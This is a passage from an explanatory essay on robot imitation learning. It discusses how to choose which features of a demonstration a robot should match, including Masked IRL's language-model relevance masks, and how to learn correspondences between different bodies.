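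Extra detail can also hurt when it is hard to measure. In *DeVI* (2026), simulated people learn to handle objects from generated videos, and rewarding the object's path across the flat image worked better than rewarding its full position and orientation in space. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a method that uses an intermediate level of detail, predicting a few key points on the hand and the object. It succeeded in 75 percent of real trials, against 1 percent for a general-purpose robot model.

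Asking the robot to match too little is harder to detect than asking it to match too much. A robot asked to match too much falls over, learns slowly or never reaches its target, which lowers its scores. When the engineer leaves out a feature that matters, the scores still look excellent because they leave it out too. Most of the studies above measure success by the features they trained on. *InterMimicGen* (2026), for instance, counts a humanoid's attempt as successful if it avoids a fall and large errors in the body's motion, the object's motion and the interaction between them. By that standard, a robot that put the box in the right place in its own way could fail. None of these success rates measures whether the person in the recording would have been satisfied. To find out, a researcher would have to ask that person, or at least check for side effects that the reward leaves out.

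### Learning which features matter

One way to choose features with less guesswork is to have the demonstrator say what matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, studied a robot arm that hands a person a coffee mug near a table and a laptop. The state has 19 components, including the positions of the gripper, the person and the laptop. For each demonstration, the user adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a language model marks which components are relevant to it. Reward inference then proceeds as usual, with an added penalty:

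sum over irrelevant components j of | r(s with component j changed at random) − r(s) |

The penalty discourages the reward from depending on anything the language model marked as irrelevant, but it doesn't delete that information. Deleting it worked poorly when the language model made mistakes. A method that used the instruction without marking components needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform comparably. On a real robot arm, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45 percent smaller with the penalty than with that method.

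With clear instructions, the language model found every relevant component, though about a fifth of those it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9 percent of the relevant components, and almost half of those it marked were irrelevant. It tended to include too much rather than too little, which is the safer mistake. But it could choose only from the 19 components supplied, none of which records whether the coffee has spilled.

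Hwang and colleagues clarify vague instructions by having a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and explain the difference. This assumes the demonstrator could have taken the shortest path. In the garden, a language model that wasn't told about the locked gate might interpret "Go this way" to mean that the walker wanted to avoid the flowers.

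Comparing several demonstrators can suggest which features matter without anyone having to explain. If ten people carry a full mug across a room by ten different paths but all keep it within a few degrees of upright, the tilt probably matters more than the path. An engineer could divide the error in each feature by how much that feature varied among the demonstrators, so that the features that varied least count most. But as with rewards inferred from several demonstrators, this can mistake a shared limitation, such as lacking the key, for a shared aim.

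### Learning how one body corresponds to another

Other methods learn a translation between bodies. Early versions needed recordings of both bodies doing the same practice tasks, aligned in time. *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations* (Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for this alignment, though both bodies still have to perform the same practice tasks. One network learns to translate each of the demonstrator's states into a learner state, so that the translated movements look like the learner's own. A second network translates back and must recover the original state.

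These conditions still permit bad translations. A translation could map the start of a task to its end, and translating back would still recover the original state exactly. Raychaudhuri and colleagues therefore also require a translated state to be equally far along in the task. They can then translate a demonstration of a new task, work out the actions and train the learner to copy them, with no further trial and error. But the learner must already have good recordings of the practice tasks, and those tasks must cover whatever the new task needs. If no practice task involved a full cup, the translation may not preserve the difference between a level cup and a tilted one.

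In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) do without practice tasks. They compress the demonstrator's state to keep information relevant to the task and discard what is specific to the demonstrator's body or surroundings, and they learn the translation and the learner's policy together. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, Choi, Han and colleagues work from images. Their method separates each image into features of the body and surroundings and features of the behaviour, combines the behaviour from one body with the appearance of the other, and checks that the behaviour can be recovered from the resulting image. It needs recordings of both bodies moving at random, as well as the skilled demonstration.

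Choi and colleagues' method defines the features of behaviour as those that distinguish skilled movement from random movement. That helps a three-jointed arm learn from a two-jointed one, but it can't separate the demonstrator's purpose from their habits or constraints. If someone always walks around the hedge, the method would count the detour as part of the behaviour whether they were protecting the flowers, enjoying the walk or locked out, because a random walker wouldn't consistently take it.
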